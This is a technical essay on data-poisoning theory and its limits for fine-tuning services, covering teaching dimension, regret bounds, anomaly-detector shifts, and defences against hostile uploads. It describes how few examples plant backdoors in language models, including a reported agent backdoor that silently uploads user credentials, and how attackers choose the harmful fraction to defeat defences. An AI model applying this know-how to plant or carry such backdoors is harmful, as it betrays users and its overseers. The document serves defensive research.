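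Suppose a spam filter scores each email from 1 to 1,000,000 and blocks those at or above a threshold, so there are a million possible thresholds. To teach the threshold 613,204, the teacher shows one email with a score of 613,203 labelled "not spam" and one with a score of 613,204 labelled "spam". No other threshold fits both, so the teaching dimension is 2, and it would still be 2 with a billion thresholds.

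A learner who can ask for the label of any score needs about 20 questions, because each answer halves the range. A learner who receives emails with random scores needs 1.5 million of them on average before both of the crucial scores turn up. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 questions, or 2 examples chosen by a teacher.

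An attacker who supplies every example can be far more powerful than one who corrupts a large share of them, because the first can also choose exactly which examples are missing. The two emails in the spam example can both be labelled correctly by the standard of the person who chose the threshold.

Some classes are much harder to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a class where one rule labels every input positive and each other rule labels all but one input positive. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher has to show every input, because any input left out could be the negative one. With 1,000 inputs, the teaching dimension is 1,000, although the VC dimension is 1. Without the all-positive rule, the teaching dimension falls to 1, because each remaining rule can be identified by its negative input. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves that the teaching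 dimension is exponential for a more natural class, short logical formulas made only of "and" and "or".

These numbers are large partly because the examples must work on every consistent learner. An attacker usually faces one particular learner, and knowing how it works can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A support vector machine, for example, places a linear boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. According to Zhu and colleagues, two examples are enough to teach it any such boundary in any number of dimensions. The teacher places them on opposite sides of the intended boundary, so that it cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

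Knowing the learner also helps an attacker overcome a penalty on large changes. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0 and predicts y = θx. The learner minimises

(θx − y)² + λθ².

With one example at x = 1, the result is θ = y/(1 + λ). To teach θ = 1 when λ = 1, the teacher must use y = 2, because the true value y = 1 gives only θ = 1/2. When λ = 99, the teacher must use y = 100. A larger penalty therefore only makes the teacher exaggerate more. If a hard limit kept θ from exceeding 1/2, no value of y could push it higher. The experiments by Chen, Shen and colleagues used a penalty on the distance from the earlier weights, whereas their theorem assumes a hard limit. In those experiments, a file with a strong enough pull might overcome part of the penalty.

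If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is certain to teach θ exactly. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher who prepares for λ = 1 when it is really 2 gets θ = 2/3 instead of 1. But the teacher may be able to work out λ from the trained learner's predictions and try again. Keeping a provider's training settings secret would therefore slow down an attacker who can query the tuned model and pay for another run, but probably wouldn't stop them.

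### Attacks as teaching

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat an attacker as a teacher with bad intentions. The attacker begins with someone else's training data D₀ and changes them into D. The learner, who notices nothing, trains on D and obtains a model θ_D. The attacker chooses D to minimise

R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀).

The risk R is small if the model does what the attacker wants. The effort E measures how much the attacker changed the data, since small changes are harder to detect. The attacker chooses the data D to minimise the total of R and E. This puts one optimisation problem inside another, because evaluating each choice of D requires working out what model the learner would produce from it. Such problems are hard in general. For learners with a smooth, well-behaved training problem, Mei and Zhu replace the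 inner problem with equations that its solution must satisfy. They can then adjust the data step by step in a direction that reduces the total.

One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the original data falls by about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend by flattening the line.

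The best attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker tilts the whole series, lowering the early values and raising the late ones. Shifting each value by 0.1 days per year of distance from 1950 is enough, so no value moves by more than 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, adding about 170 frozen days to it.

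The share of bad examples is about 99 percent in the first attack and 1 percent in the second, but the first would be much harder to notice. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check the items an attacker would be most likely to change, such as extreme values. An analyst would surely question a year with 170 extra days of ice, but a five-day change wouldn't stand out from ordinary variation between years.

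A customer who writes a whole fine-tuning file has no original data to imitate, so the term E(D, D₀) loses its usual meaning. It then includes only the effort and expense of writing the examples, training the model and getting the file past the provider's checks. Zhu and colleagues' more general version of the problem covers this case in two forms, neither of which contains η. The teacher either minimises effort and expense while reaching an acceptable model, or gets as close as possible to the desired model within a fixed budget.

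### Competing with the best expert

Barreno and colleagues suggest defending against an attacker who controls all the training data by combining the predictions of M experts, such as spam filters built on different principles. In each of K rounds, an email arrives, the experts and the defender predict its label, and the defender then finds out the true label. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The defender's regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

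This approach does not assume a clean distribution. Without a probabilistic model, one can't define risk, the expected loss on new data, so *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) measures the loss on the sequence that actually occurs. The approach compares this loss with the experts' losses because, as *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) notes, no method beats random guessing in the worst case. In that paper's setting, the adversary chooses both the outcomes and the experts' predictions.

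The defender can keep the regret low by predicting a weighted average of the experts' predictions. Each expert's weight is e^(−aL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and a is a small positive number, so an expert who keeps making mistakes quickly loses influence.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at M. After K rounds, the sum is at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−aL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. In a round in which the defender's loss is ℓ, the sum becomes at most e^(−aℓ + a²/8) times as large. If the defender's total loss is L_D, it follows that

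e^(−aL*) ≤ M e^(−aL_D + a²K/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L_D − L* ≤ (ln M)/a + aK/8.

A small a makes the first term large, because the defender is slow to abandon bad experts. A large a makes the second term large, because the defender overreacts to single rounds. The best choice is a = √(8 ln M / K), which makes the two terms equal and gives

regret ≤ √((K/2) ln M).

With K = 10,000 rounds and M = 10 experts, a is about 0.043, each term is about 54, and the regret is at most about 107, just over 1 percent of the number of rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi require the loss to be a convex function of the prediction. The distance between a predicted probability and the true label meets this condition. The defender needs to know K in advance to set a to this value. A defender who doesn't know K can let a shrink over time, which roughly doubles the bound, to about 215.

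The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, so it is consistent with the argument that the file carries no information. If the best expert's total loss is 4,000, the defender's is at most 4,107. If the attacker fools all ten experts in every round, the defender can also be wrong in every round and still have no regret. Barreno and colleagues hope that fooling a varied set of experts is harder than fooling one, and that the defender can add a new expert whenever an attack succeeds.

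### When the attacker also supplies the answers

The regret bound is useful for a spam filter because the defender measures losses against true labels. The filter also has to stop the attacker's emails, so a low loss on them is useful.

In supervised fine-tuning, the labels are the customer's own answers. Suppose a provider combines ten experts and uses the customer's file to set their weights. Nine of the experts refuse dangerous requests and one complies. The customer sends 10,000 dangerous requests, each with a helpful answer. If the loss measures disagreement with these answers, the compliant expert has a loss of 0 in every round and the others have a loss of 1.

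The bound now helps the attacker. The best expert's total loss is 0, so the combined model's total loss can't exceed 107, which means the model must comply with nearly all the requests. With a = 0.043, the compliant expert has more than half of the weight after 52 examples and more than 99 percent after 159. A method with lower regret would start complying even sooner.

The provider could score the answers by its own standard instead. The bound would then guarantee that, on the prompts the attacker chose, the combined model is almost as safe as the safest expert. But the provider would need a trusted judgement for each of those prompts, so the attacker would no longer be supplying all the information.

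The provider could also include only experts it has already checked. If every expert gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of at most 1 percent, then any weighted average of those probabilities is also at most 1 percent, whatever is in the file. This guarantee holds at η = 1 and doesn't need the regret bound, because it comes from the choice of experts. The customer's examples can only change the weights of ten existing models, so this approach can't serve a customer whose task requires something that none of the ten can do.

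## Counting the attacker's examples instead of their share

If an attacker writes the whole fine-tuning file, the attacker's share η is 1 whether the file has ten examples or a million, though the attacker can presumably do less with ten. A limit on the number of examples might therefore be informative even when a limit on the share is not. Experiments on language models since 2025 also suggest that the number often matters more than the share.

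### A share of which data?

So far η has been a share of the examples in one fine-tuning run. The same attack looks negligible when measured as a share of all the text the model was trained on. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and a hostile customer uploads 1,000 fine-tuning examples of 200 tokens each. The customer supplies all the data for the run but only 0.00008 percent of the total. If Kearns and Li's results applied to the pooled data, they would seem to allow an error below one in a million.

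Those results apply to learners that weigh all the examples together. Pretraining data affect fine-tuning only through the starting weights, so later data can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues show how little the earlier data can matter. They took published copies of Pythia, an open model, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining text, and trained each on a few fully poisoned batches. They were trying to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the model was to switch from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-looking words. With the same learning rate, four poisoned batches were enough for all three copies. For the last copy, those batches were about 0.003 percent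 of the clean and poisoned data combined.

The order of the data also matters, although the pooled share doesn't reflect it. When Souly and colleagues resumed training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly faded. In a fine-tuning test on a Llama model, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Clean data can also have some effect when it comes first. In the same series of tests, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end, after the clean examples. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

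The share of poisoned data that researchers study also depends on the attacker they assume. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most work on backdoors has poisoned 5 percent of the training data or less because it assumes an attacker with little control over training. A malicious model builder, however, could poison the entire training set.

### An anomaly detector under full control

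One bound that remains informative when the attacker supplies all the data comes from computer security. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that monitors requests to a web server. It represents each request as a point, stores the average of n earlier points as a centre, and raises an alarm if a new point is farther than a radius r from that centre. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the centre with each point it accepts.

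The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request currently outside the radius r. They know everything about the detector and can send new points, but they can't alter the stored ones. The best strategy is to send a point at distance r from the centre, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts it and the centre moves slightly. The attacker then repeats this from the new centre.

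If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point is one of n + 1 points and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The next moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the total shift is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

A detector that never drops old points adapts slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. If it instead drops one old point for each new one, each attack point moves the centre by 1/n radii, so i attack points move it by i/n radii. (In the simplest version, the dropped point is a copy of the current average.) To move the centre by 2 radii, the attacker needs about 6.4n points if the detector keeps old points and 2n if it drops them. For 5 radii, the numbers are about 147n and 5n.

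The attacker supplies every new point in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly the old data lose their influence. By the time the centre has moved 2 radii, the original points have about 13.5 percent of the weight in either detector's average. But the attacker supplied 86 percent of all the points the first detector ever received, and 67 percent of those the second received. This pooled share is misleading because the second detector phases out old points.

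Kloft and Laskov also consider an attacker who competes with honest traffic. Each new point comes from the attacker with probability η, and the detector drops old points. Honest points pull the centre back toward its original position, more strongly the farther it has moved. If D is the expected shift in radii, it changes with each new point by

[η − (1 − η)D]/n.

This is zero when D = η/(1 − η), the ratio of bad points to honest ones. The last column of the table counts all the points that arrive, including the honest ones.

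| Bad share η | Expected shift in the long run | Points until the expected shift is 2 radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 radii | never |
| 0.5 | 1 radius | never |
| 0.9 | 9 radii | 2.5n |
| 0.99 | 99 radii | 2.04n |
| 1 | no limit | 2n |

An attacker with no more than two thirds of the traffic can't reach an expected shift of 2 radii however long they try. Above two thirds, only the number of points limits them. The formula for the expected shift after i points is

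D = [1 − (1 − (1 − η)/n)^i] × η/(1 − η).

When η is close to 1, the expression in square brackets is about i(1 − η)/n. The factor 1 − η then cancels, leaving ηi/n, which becomes i/n at η = 1. So the limit based on the count still applies at full control, where the limit based on the share disappears.

The values of 9 and 99 radii depend on the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. Honest points lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved more than 2 radii, a real detector would reject all of them and update only on the attacker's points. An attacker with 90 percent of the traffic would then fully control the updates. To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov stop the updates if the detector raises too many false alarms.

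In tests on recorded web traffic, the attacks needed much smaller shifts, less than 0.2 radii. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2 percent, a simulated attack succeeded at 16 percent and failed at 14 percent. An attacker with full control never needed more points than about 35 percent of the detector's original 250.

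All these bounds rely on the filter. The detector rejects any point farther than r from the centre, so no single point can move the centre by more than r/n. Without the filter, one point could move the centre arbitrarily far, as it can any other mean.

This applies to language models only by analogy. The learning rate limits how far each training step moves the weights, a bit like r/n, and one can also limit the number of steps. But a model's weights aren't an average of its examples, and no theorem gives the distance between a safe model and a dangerous one. The steps also don't simply add up. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at one sixteenth of the learning rate, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 percent success rate rose from 20 to 90. If only the total distance mattered, it would have risen to 320.

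### 250 documents

Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining data usually fixed the share of poisoned data, for example at 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which would be hard for an attacker to plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. In each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. They trained three models with different random seeds for each number of documents, 72 models in all.

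Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successful attack makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They judged that a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

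The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The share is more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack was not visibly less effective.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions and examples of refusals with poisoned examples that trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a file 100 times as large requires only about three more poisoned examples, though they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

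The researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor. The success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the file contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The researchers wrote or chose every example in these files, so they had full control in the strict sense. The clean examples represent what an honest customer would have supplied.

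The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it does depend on other things, such as the learning rate and how densely the poisoned examples are packed into batches. Later training can also undo the attack. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of correct behaviour, in which the model answered German questions in English, reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 percent.

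### Why the theorems still hold

Just 250 poisoned documents are enough for a reliable backdoor, even when they make up 0.00016 percent of the training data. A contamination bound might still guarantee a tiny error at that share, because it limits error on the clean distribution. If a clean input contains the trigger with probability w, a model that misbehaves on all triggered inputs and no others has an error of w. When the attacker invents a phrase that nobody else uses, w is practically zero, so even a perfect backdoor can satisfy a very strict bound.

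The attacker also has very little competition on triggered inputs. Among the training examples that contain the trigger, the attacker's share is

η / (η + (1 − η)w).

Suppose there are 250 poisoned documents and 10 million honest ones, and one honest document in a million contains the trigger. The attacker then supplies 250 of the 260 triggered documents, or 96 percent. If no honest document contains it, the attacker supplies 100 percent, and adding more clean documents doesn't change this. The attacker fully controls the data that determines how the model should respond to the trigger, even if η is tiny for the whole training set.

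This explanation is an inference from the theorems and the experiments, and Souly and colleagues don't prove it. It suggests that a fixed number of poisoned documents would stop being enough if the trigger were common. If 1 percent of honest documents contained the trigger, those 100,000 documents would outnumber the 250 poisoned ones, and their number would grow with the data set.

Kearns and Li's adversary also concentrates on rare emails, but those emails have to be common enough in clean data for wrong answers on them to raise the error to ε. Someone who plants a backdoor wants to keep the error on clean data low.

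Local full control doesn't explain why the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents rather than at 5 or 5,000, or why training on clean text without the trigger can gradually remove a backdoor. The same weights handle triggered and ordinary inputs, so training on one kind can change the response to the other.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation. The setting is two classes of normally distributed points. The attacker shifts a few points from one class in a fixed direction, the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. For a linear classifier, the shift needed for a given success rate grows in proportion to η^(−1/2) as η, the share of bad examples, falls. If the model can also learn a feature that responds to the trigger, the shift grows only as η^(−1/4). To use a hundredth as many bad examples, the attacker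 needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to η².

This would help explain why neural networks are vulnerable at very small shares, but it doesn't imply that the attacker needs a constant number of examples. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it depends only on the attacker's share, and a trigger of fixed strength still requires some minimum share.

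### Different numbers for different behaviours

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that runs commands on a user's computer. When the system date was in 2026, the model was meant to upload the user's credentials alongside its normal work, without mentioning the upload. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181.

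Training never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but usually did with about 1,000 or more. Grouping the runs by the poisoned share of the data showed no steady trend. This supports counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their share, although the amount of benign data varied only by a factor of four, compared with 100 in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their backdoor success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

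The ratio of poisoned to benign examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models uploaded credentials on at most 2 percent of untriggered requests. When they did, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. This fits the idea of local control, because the benign examples compete with the poisoned ones on ordinary requests, so the share matters there.

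Two other results connect the share of bad data with behaviour on ordinary inputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage to a model's perplexity on clean text follows an approximate power law in that share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds slanted public discussions to pretraining data to make models prefer one entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when the discussions made up 0.001 percent of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01 percent and by 18.6 points at 0.1 percent. But the number of planted tokens presumably rose along with the share, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two mattered.

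Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable after further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in pretraining data and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean examples. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". They pretrained every model on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the model with 0.6 billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once on 13.1 percent of prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the 1.7 billion model and 92.7 percent for the 4 billion model.

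The number of poisoned tokens was the same in all three cases, so model size mattered. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when 0.0005 percent of its training data was poisoned, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. In the propaganda experiments, by contrast, the larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning, under 15 percent at 1.3 billion parameters compared with about 40 percent at 65 million. The two projects differ in the behaviour they plant and in the later training, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

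### When clean examples strengthen an attack

The number of poisoned examples can also be a poor guide to their effect if one ignores the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never used German for anyone else.

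With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can associate German with the task instead of the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the association, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simple regression model, the fraction of the trait that gets through is

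L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changes connected with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. For p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is about 0.03 without clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000 of them. Even with unlimited clean data, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/p), so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, it was about 500.

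A customer with full control can write both kinds of list, so η is 1 for every mixture, but the success rate can range from zero to at least 72 percent. Counting the suspicious-looking examples wouldn't predict the result either, because the harmless-looking ones help create the backdoor.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The number of bad examples that a poisoning-resistant learner can tolerate may depend on how much clean data the task requires. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n bad ones for that input, up to a constant factor. The adversary knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, the lethal dose would be on the order of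 100 bad examples.

Intuitively, if a learner needs n examples and one example in n is bad, a random sample of n will probably contain a bad one. Wang and colleagues support this with two theorems. Suppose two possible clean distributions require different answers for the input, and δ is the total variation distance between them. A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make them look identical by changing about δN of the N training examples. If 1/δ examples are also enough for the learner, then n is about 1/δ and the adversary needs about N/n changes.

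Often 1/δ examples aren't enough. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time differ by δ = 0.01, but telling them apart takes thousands of tosses rather than a hundred. To hide the difference, an adversary would still have to change about 1 percent of the tosses, far more than N/n. The formula seems too pessimistic when the labels are very noisy.

A simple defence comes close to the conjectured limit. It divides the training set into N/n groups of n examples, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a majority vote. With 50,000 examples and groups of 500, there are 100 votes. If there are two possible labels and 90 models choose the right one, the attacker must add at least 40 bad examples to force a tie, because each enters only one group and can change at most one vote. If the models can learn from smaller groups, there are more votes and the defence tolerates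 more bad examples. Wang and colleagues made smaller groups workable by giving each model artificially varied copies of its images. This doubled the number of bad examples the defence is guaranteed to tolerate on one image data set and tripled it on another, without losing accuracy.

The conjecture appears to remain unproved in general. Wang and colleagues proved it for several special cases, including one where the learner can only memorise a separate label for each input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats it as a conjecture and adds that it overestimates the effectiveness of attacks meant to cause errors on many inputs at once. Each input may have its own lethal dose, but the bad examples that work for one input may not work for another.

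Under the conjecture, the lethal dose grows in proportion to N if n stays the same. This applies to the best possible defence, so it doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough for every size of training set under ordinary training, which is not designed to resist poisoning. To be sure that a majority vote would withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need more than 500 models, each trained on a different part of the text. With a data set of 260 billion tokens, each model would get about half a billion, far too few for a good language model.

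Voting can't help when the attacker is a customer who writes the whole file, because every group then consists of the attacker's examples. A larger file raises the lethal dose N/n, but the attacker supplies all N examples, which is always n times that dose.

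## Fine-tuning services that add trusted data or limit what training can change

A provider that runs the training can add its own examples to a customer's file. Even a hostile customer then supplies only part of the data, so η falls below 1. Applying the classical bounds would still require a great many trusted examples, and their guarantees don't quite match what a fine-tuning service needs.

### How much trusted data the bounds require

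Suppose a hostile customer uploads U examples and the provider adds T trusted ones. The attacker's share is then

η = U/(U + T).

To keep η under Kearns and Li's ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) for deterministic hypotheses, the provider needs T > U/ε. Their guarantee for the rule with the fewest disagreements requires η < ε/4, which means T > U(4/ε − 1). For an upload of 1,000 examples, this gives:

| Target error ε | Trusted examples needed to get under the ceiling | Trusted examples needed for η < ε/4 |
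|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 10,000 | more than 39,000 |
| 0.01 | more than 100,000 | more than 399,000 |
| 0.001 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 3,999,000 |

Randomized hypotheses would roughly halve the numbers in the middle column. Even so, one pass through 40,000 examples costs about 40 times as much as one pass through the upload alone, and the provider would pay this for every customer. A model that mishandles one dangerous request in ten is also not very safe.

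Even below the ceiling, learning may require more examples than the pool contains. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that at a distance Δ below the ceiling, a class with VC dimension d requires at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. With 11,000 trusted examples and ε = 0.1, Δ is about 0.0076. Ignoring constants, the pool of 12,000 examples is too small for any class with d above about 80. With 39,000 trusted examples, the limit on d is about 2,600. An adapter with millions of adjustable numbers almost certainly has a far larger VC dimension.

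### Why the theorem doesn't transfer directly

The calculation treats the provider's examples as the clean distribution and the customer's as noise. If the provider only wanted to learn the clean distribution, it could train on its own examples alone, since it knows which ones it added. A learner in the semi-verified model has this advantage too, but Kearns and Li's learner doesn't. The provider also trains on the upload because it describes the customer's task. A model that learned nothing from the upload could meet the theorem's standard perfectly, but the customer would get no benefit from the fine-tuning.

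Ordinary training is also not a robust estimator. It lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the example's answer. An answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one with probability 0.0001 adds 9.2. One very surprising example can therefore count as much as almost 90 ordinary ones, a little like an outlier in a mean. But training takes a limited number of steps and starts from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, so it might tolerate more bad data than the theorem suggests.

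The most serious problem is that η weights all examples equally. Adding 39,000 recipes to an upload of 1,000 harmful answers lowers η to 2.5 percent, but the attacker still supplies every example of how to respond to a dangerous request. As with backdoor triggers, the attacker's share of examples with the same kind of input seems to be what matters.

An experiment by Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, supports this. They fine-tuned the model Gemma 3 4B on uploads of 1,000 examples, which combined film reviews labelled by sentiment (the honest part) with harmful answers to dangerous requests. One defence they tested simply mixed in 100 safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 dangerous test prompts that another model judged unsafe.

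| Harmful examples in the upload | Their share among examples with dangerous requests, after mixing | Harmful score without defence | Harmful score with 100 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 34.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 51.0 | 16.7 |
| 150 | 60% | 53.0 | 24.2 |
| 200 | 67% | 54.1 | 32.7 |
| 250 | 71% | 53.8 | 37.5 |

The customer supplies 91 percent of the data in every row, so η can't explain the differences. The number of harmful examples and their share of the answers to dangerous requests rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. But without a defence, the harmful score hardly changes after the first 100 harmful examples, while in the mixed runs it keeps rising. This suggests that the harmful and safe answers are competing.

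The choice of safety examples may matter as well as their number. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examines a related problem, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The best overall of the methods it compares was to mix in safety examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does.

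### Who chooses the harmful fraction?

The table follows a convention in research on fine-tuning defences, in which the experimenter sets p, the harmful fraction of the upload. Huang and colleagues give two reasons an upload might contain harmful data. The customer might have collected it by accident, which they consider more common, or might want to get the provider into trouble by training the model on harmful data and then blaming the provider for the answers that come from its servers.

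Fixing p makes sense when contamination is accidental, because p then depends on where the data came from. A deliberate attacker chooses p, so a defence should be judged by its result at the worst value between 0 and 1. Many papers report averages over several values of p, which mean little against such an attacker. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, plain mixing gave an average harmful score of 22.8, but an attacker limited to the five tested values would choose p = 0.25 and get 37.5.

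Most defence papers nevertheless test small values of p. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody can separate harmful examples from benign ones, and *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes users who add harmful data on purpose, but neither goes beyond p = 0.25 in its main comparison. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.3 "extreme". *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses 0.5 as its standard setting, and *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 0.9. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) defines the upload as a mixture with an unknown p but tests only p = 1.

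| Source | Usual p | Largest p in the main tests | What the provider has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.2 | safe and harmful answers to dangerous prompts |
| Yi and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.25 | 100 safety examples |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.25 | safe and harmful answers to dangerous prompts |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 dangerous prompts |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 safety examples |
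| Hu and colleagues | varies | 0.9 | a safety test |
| Akram and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 5,000 safe and 1,000 harmful answers |

Researchers have a practical reason to avoid p = 1. They want to know whether a defence spoils the customer's task, and a file containing only harmful answers has no other task to measure. Akram and colleagues report no task accuracy for this reason. A provider that can recognise such a file also loses little by rejecting it. This supports combining these defences with screening, but it isn't evidence of how they perform at the values of p that researchers left out.

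The results at p = 1 aren't encouraging. Akram and colleagues prepared Llama 2 7B with three defences that act before fine-tuning, then trained each version for one pass over 500 harmful examples. All three versions refused all ten test prompts before the attack, but only two to five afterwards. The test is tiny, with one run per defence and no undefended model for comparison. In a second run, the version that had refused two prompts refused four.

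The attacker also chooses the size of the file, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Liu and colleagues kept p at 0.1 and found that increasing the upload from 500 to 2,500 examples had no clear effect on the harmfulness of an undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues kept p at 0.2 and found that larger uploads made their undefended model less safe.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

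The defences in the table use far fewer trusted examples than Kearns and Li's bounds require. They can do so because the provider knows which examples are its own and can treat them differently, and because it has the released model. A provider with 100 safety examples could, for instance, give them extra weight in the loss:

L = L_customer + ρ L_safety.

If both losses are averages, the customer's data has a weighted share of 1/(1 + ρ), which is below 1/11 when ρ > 10. But counting each of 100 examples 100 times provides less information than 10,000 different examples would.

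Nguyen and colleagues instead reduce the weight of individual customer examples. Their method, Antibody, uses the model itself to judge whether an answer is suspicious. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y, it calculates

r = log [P(y | x) / P(refusal | x)],

where "refusal" is a stock sentence declining to help. A safety-trained model should find the refusal relatively likely if the request is dangerous, which makes r low. Within each batch, example i then gets the weight

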